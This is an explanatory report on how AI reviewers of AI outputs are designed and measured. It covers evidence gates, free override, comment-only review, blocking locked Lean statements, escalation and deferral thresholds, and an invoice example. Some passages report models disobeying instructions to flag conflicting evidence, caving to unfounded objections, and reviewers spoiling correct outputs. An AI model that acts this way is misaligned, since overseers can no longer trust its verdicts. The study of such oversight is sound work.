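In an earlier and simpler test, only one policy in each task obeyed the rule. The gate prevented eight wrongful reversals by Qwen and blocked two of its repairs. For Mistral, it prevented five wrongful reversals and blocked no repairs. If only one option is permitted, evidence about the rule is enough to identify the correct option, so a gate blocks very few repairs.

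A program could have found every violation in these tasks without a reviewer, because it had all the data. An evidence gate is more useful when evidence is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding an input that crashes software may take hours, but anyone can confirm the crash by running the software once with that input.

### Why the better rule depends on the mix of proposals

Whether the gate beats free override depends on how many proposals of each kind the first model makes. Let π_C, π_V and π_U be the shares of proposals that are correct, in violation, and permitted but suboptimal. Let δ be the gate's advantage over free override for each kind, measured as the difference in how often the final choice is the best one. Then

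overall advantage of the gate = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

The violation term is close to zero in Ali's results, so the choice depends mostly on the other two terms. For Qwen on portfolios, the gate gains 59.4 points on correct proposals and loses 51.0 on suboptimal ones. If *c* is the share of correct proposals among those that obey the rules, the gate does better when 59.4*c* is greater than 51.0(1 − *c*), which means when *c* is above 46.2%. For Mistral the threshold is 68.3%. On the policy tasks, where free override rarely improved anything, the thresholds are only 2.3% and 6.6%.

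Suppose a first model makes 1,000 portfolio proposals that all obey the rules, and 600 are the best available. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate would save about 356 right proposals and give up 204 improvements, so the gate is better. With Mistral, it would save about 244 and give up 350, so free override is better. Knowing the first model's accuracy is therefore not enough to choose between the two rules.

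Ali also had each model make its own proposals on the 96 policy tasks and then review them in a separate call. Of Qwen's proposals, 8 were correct, 14 were violations and 74 were suboptimal. Free override corrected two errors but spoiled seven of the correct proposals, while the gate corrected one error and spoiled none. Mistral made only four correct proposals. Free override spoiled all four but corrected six errors, so it did slightly better than the gate, which changed no outcomes.

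These mixes are specific to this test. Most of the suboptimal proposals put the protected person's wishes ahead of everyone else's, as if the models had misread the task. A clearer prompt might therefore change the mix, and so change which rule works better.

### Letting the reviewer choose

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have pushed the reviewers to change things. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose "retain", "replace" or "escalate". The reviewer was instructed to escalate if it couldn't verify the comparison.

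| What the reviewer did, out of 48 proposals of each kind | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled a right proposal | 0 | 48 |
| Brought a violation within the rule | 27 | 47 |
| Made a suboptimal proposal optimal | 0 | 30 |
| Turned a suboptimal proposal into a violation | 0 | 5 |

The new choice stopped Qwen from spoiling correct proposals, but largely by making it intervene less. Qwen kept every suboptimal proposal and 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Neither model escalated any cases.

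A menu of this kind works only if the reviewer can detect its own likely errors, and Mistral evidently couldn't. Ali's test doesn't show whether the difference came from the wording, the layout of the form or how developers trained each model. But when Ali applied the gate to Mistral's new reviews, it still preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, though it also blocked the 30 improvements.

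Asking for more evidence doesn't necessarily make a reviewer better either. When Ali added one more figure to the original form, Mistral's recommendations were optimal in 34 of 288 cases instead of 24, but Qwen's fell from 23 to 17. Software couldn't read 38 of Mistral's longer forms.

These results come from two small models choosing from tables of seven options, with the right answer known in advance. The exact rates won't carry over to stronger models or to open-ended writing.

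### Comments and blocks

A reviewer that can only comment can't make a correct output wrong by itself. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT, which pointed out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI paid programmers to hide bugs in code and then rate critiques of it, and trained CriticGPT on the ratings. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

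Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Contractors who could delete or edit CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another person read the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. This comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the people who read them.

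OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and the programmer decides what to do about each comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI deliberately let this reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth making only if

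*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > 0

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what a right comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the extra damage from a false alarm. Rearranged, the condition is *p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should mention it when it is at least 21% sure. If the bug would take only six minutes to fix, the reviewer should be about 94% sure. A comment about a typo that would take less than five minutes to fix isn't worth making, even if the reviewer is certain.

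By October 2025 the system handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. On pull requests that Codex, the company's coding agent, had written entirely, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written ones. These figures don't measure the harm rate, because programmers may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

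Comment-only review is less safe when the reader is another model. The reader has to reject mistaken comments, and Tang and Lin found that models often abandon correct answers when someone objects without good reason. Sending the output back to the first model carries the same risk.

Blocking avoids that risk because the reviewer doesn't have to persuade anybody. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) applies it to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, so people have to review the statements. Once they have checked a statement or definition, they can lock it. ProofPatch then blocks later changes to its meaning, whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. If an agent attempted the change, the tool sends it a report so that it can try again. In 344 runs with an AI agent,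 no change to a locked statement got through.

In one ProofPatch example, a colleague rewrites a function that moves a number into a given range. Every proof still works, but the function now gives a different answer when the lower limit is above the upper one. ProofPatch blocks the change and reopens six earlier reviews. All six are still valid, so the false alarms take up some time but introduce no errors. Blocking does more harm when someone urgently needs an answer, such as a nurse waiting to find out what dose of a medicine to give.

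### A verdict for cases the reviewer can't settle

A reviewer that can only uphold or overturn a decision has to guess when the evidence doesn't settle the case. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models, could also mark a question "uncertain". *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 uncertain.

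The team marked a question uncertain if settling it would have required unusual assumptions, an outside authority or specialist knowledge that the team lacked, or if experts still disagreed. Each uncertain question has a label giving the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it. With only two verdicts, the team would have had to approve or rewrite more than a quarter of the exam without good grounds.

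The team was also cautious about revisions, having two groups of experts separately propose each revision and other experts make the final choice. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the wording or the official answer had changed. This suggests most of the revisions were right, but the team had used leading models to help check the questions, so the scores aren't fully independent evidence.

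A reviewer can also use a third verdict to state what information is missing. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform. One employee, the "maker", rejects an appeal, and another, the "checker", reviews it. Checkers often overturn a rejection because they did something the maker didn't, such as contacting a supplier to confirm an invoice. A model that sees only the maker's file can't determine what the supplier would say.

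Du and colleagues therefore let their model return "request more information" and name the missing check. Its agreement with human checkers rose from 70.8% to 87.5%, and to 95.8% when it could also use a structured record of past cases. Part of the first gain comes from the scoring, which counted a request as correct if the checkers had needed tools that the model lacked. The offline test probably covered only about 25 appeals, so the first gain represents about four cases.

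In live use, the system agreed with the checkers in 132 of 136 appeals, or 97.1%, although Du and colleagues report 96.3% elsewhere. It never reinstated a seller whom the checkers kept blocked. It asked for more information in four appeals, but only one needed it, and the checkers settled the other three with internal tools. The live results are therefore weak evidence of how well this third verdict works.

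Some models also choose a side when they should give a third verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models 150 claims whose evidence fact-checkers had labelled as conflicting. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The instructions forbade choosing a side when the evidence was mixed and included three examples of the "conflicting" label. A panel of three models still chose a side on 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models tested individually did so on 21.3% to 48.0%.

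One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

When Xu asked two of the models in a new session whether the evidence was two-sided, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. They could often detect the conflict, then, but their original verdicts didn't reflect it. Nobody has independently checked the labels for conflicting evidence, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable judgments.

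### How accurate the next reviewer has to be

Escalating a case helps only if the next reviewer does better than the output it might replace. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give the condition. Suppose the first model is right in a share *m* of the escalated cases and the next reviewer is right in a share *b*. The other cases don't change, so

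change in accuracy = share escalated × (*b* − *m*)

The next reviewer must therefore be more accurate than the first model on the escalated cases. Their accuracy on other cases doesn't matter.

Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers and a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was right on 92.7% of all days and about 93.05% of the escalated ones. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

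The model was slightly more accurate on the escalated days than overall because the system also escalated days that weren't among the most doubtful. Yu and colleagues treated a missed warm day as 100 times as costly as a review, so the system escalated a day the model classified as cool even if the chance of error was only 1%. With costs this unequal, a mediocre reviewer can make more mistakes than the model and still save money by catching some of the missed warm days.

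A developer should also check whether the same reduction in loss is possible without a reviewer. Measured in units of one review per day, the escalation system's loss was 0.567 with a perfect reviewer. Adjusting the model to warn of warm water more readily gave a loss of 0.596 with no reviewer.

### A worked example with invoices

Suppose a company uses a model to read the amount due on 10,000 invoices a month, and the model gets 95% right. A second model checks each amount. It flags 300 of the 500 wrong amounts and proposes the right figure for 200 of those, so its recovery rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

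If the reviewer can replace amounts freely, accuracy improves only if the harm rate is below

0.05 × 40% / 0.95 = 2.1%

or 200 of the 9,500 right amounts. To test this, the company can give the reviewer right amounts and count how many it spoils. If the true harm rate were 2.1%, the chance of seeing no wrongful reversals among *n* right amounts would be 0.979ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 143. The company therefore needs about 143 right amounts without a single wrongful reversal to show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is low enough. If one wrongful reversal turns up, it needs about 225, and if two do, about 300.

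Suppose the reviewer fails this test because it objects to 3% of the right amounts, or 285 a month. The company could still use it, but not let its objections change amounts on their own. It could require the reviewer to quote the line that shows the amount due, and have a program confirm that the line is on the invoice and that the items and tax add up to that amount. Suppose 144 objections pass this check, of which 125 correct an error and 19 replace a right amount with a wrong one. The company could also ask a clerk, who gets 95% of disputed invoices right, to settle objections.

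| Rule | Right amounts (of 10,000) | Invoices the clerk checks |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,500 | 0 |
| Replace freely | 9,415 | 0 |
| Replace with checked evidence, ignore other objections | 9,606 | 0 |
| Replace with checked evidence, escalate other objections | about 9,759 | 441 |
| Escalate every objection | about 9,771 | 585 |
| Block every disputed amount | 9,215, with 585 left blank | 0 |

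The reviewer makes the same objections in every row. Letting the reviewer replace outputs freely does more harm than good, but the evidence gate makes it useful without any human work. The first model is right in 266 of the 441 remaining disputes, or about 60%, so even a clerk who was right 70% of the time would do better. Showing the clerk the other 144 objections as well would add about 12 correct amounts and increase the clerk's work by a third.

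### Setting up the review and keeping it honest

The company can choose among these rules in six steps.

1. **Label a random sample of first outputs.** The sample should include outputs that nobody has questioned. A sample of 150 invoices would contain about 143 right amounts but only seven or eight wrong ones, too few to measure the recovery rate. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 wrong amounts. If the reviewer corrected 40 of them, the true recovery rate could still be as low as about 30%, and the harm rate would then have to be below 1.6%.

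2. **Measure both rates for each type of case.** Suppose the 10,000 invoices include 8,000 printed ones and 2,000 handwritten ones. On the printed ones, the reviewer corrects 60 amounts and spoils 250, perhaps because it confuses totals with and without tax. On the handwritten ones, it corrects 140 and spoils 35. Free replacement would lose 85 right amounts overall but gain 105 on handwritten invoices alone.

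3. **Set the costs.** A wrongful reversal that pays a supplier ten times too much may matter more than a missed error of a few cents. The company should weight its counts accordingly before comparing the rules.

4. **Choose the reviewer's power.** In this example, the company could allow free replacement on handwritten invoices, if a larger sample confirms the result, and require checked evidence on printed ones. It should escalate a type of dispute only to somebody who has proved more accurate on such disputes than the first model.

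5. **Re-judge samples of upheld and overturned outputs.** Upheld outputs reveal the errors that the reviewer missed, and overturned ones reveal the right outputs that it spoiled. Under free replacement, 285 of the 585 overturned amounts were right to begin with, so a sample of 100 overturned amounts would contain about 49 wrongful reversals. A sample of 100 from all invoices would contain about three.

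6. **Repeat the measurements when either model changes.** The company should also do this when it changes the reviewer's instructions. On the same 48 tasks, Ali's new menu raised the share of right proposals that survived Qwen's review by 81.3 percentage points, but lowered it by 10.4 points for Mistral.

Repeating the test is especially important when the first model improves, because a better first model raises the break-even ratio. The table assumes a constant recovery rate of 40%.

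| Base accuracy | Harm rate must stay below | Right outputs needed with no wrongful reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4% | 68 |
| 95% | 2.1% | 143 |
| 98% | 0.82% | 368 |
| 99% | 0.40% | 743 |

When the first model is 95% accurate, a reviewer with a harm rate of 1% corrects 200 amounts a month and spoils 95. If the company upgrades to a model that is 98% accurate, the same reviewer corrects 80 and spoils 98. The company would then need to find a more selective reviewer or restrict the current reviewer's power to change amounts.

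### Errors that no program can confirm

An evidence gate protects wrong outputs as well as right ones. A summary may leave out the one fact that matters, or a letter to a grieving customer may be accurate but cruel. No program can confirm faults like these, so the output stands even if every human reader would notice them. In Ali's portfolio test, the gate rejected 84 of 96 possible improvements.

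ProofPatch also gives reviewers checked evidence about whether a mathematical statement means what its author intended. When that evidence indicated that a statement was unfaithful, it was right 88% to 96% of the time. But it can still miss errors, and Che and colleagues leave the final judgment to the human reviewer.

The check may also be incomplete. The invoice program checks that the sums add up, but it wouldn't detect that the company had already paid the same invoice last month. Ali points out that a gate with an incomplete rule can very reliably preserve the wrong objective.

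Defenders of gates can reply that a gate limits only what the reviewer may do alone. An objection without proof can still go to a person or a more expensive model. Ali suggests combining a gate with this kind of referral but didn't test it. In the invoice example, the combination produces at most 12 fewer correct amounts than having the clerk check every objection.

The reply is weaker when nobody is available to take the escalated cases, or when there are too many of them. The developer then has to either ignore unproved objections or trust them, and should use the measured rates to choose. If the first model is usually wrong on some type of case and the reviewer is usually right, free replacement is the better rule for those cases, even without proof. A learned gate, which predicts from past cases whether a revision will help, may also let through some good corrections that no program could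 confirm.

Developers can also let the reviewer gather more evidence. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole codebase and run the code. A reviewer that can run code can support an objection with a failing test that a program can rerun.

If the company ignores unproved objections, it should still record them and have someone check a sample. In the invoice example, 175 of the 441 unproved objections concern amounts that are wrong. A sample of 50 would probably include about 20 of these, enough to show that it is worth having a clerk check unproved objections.
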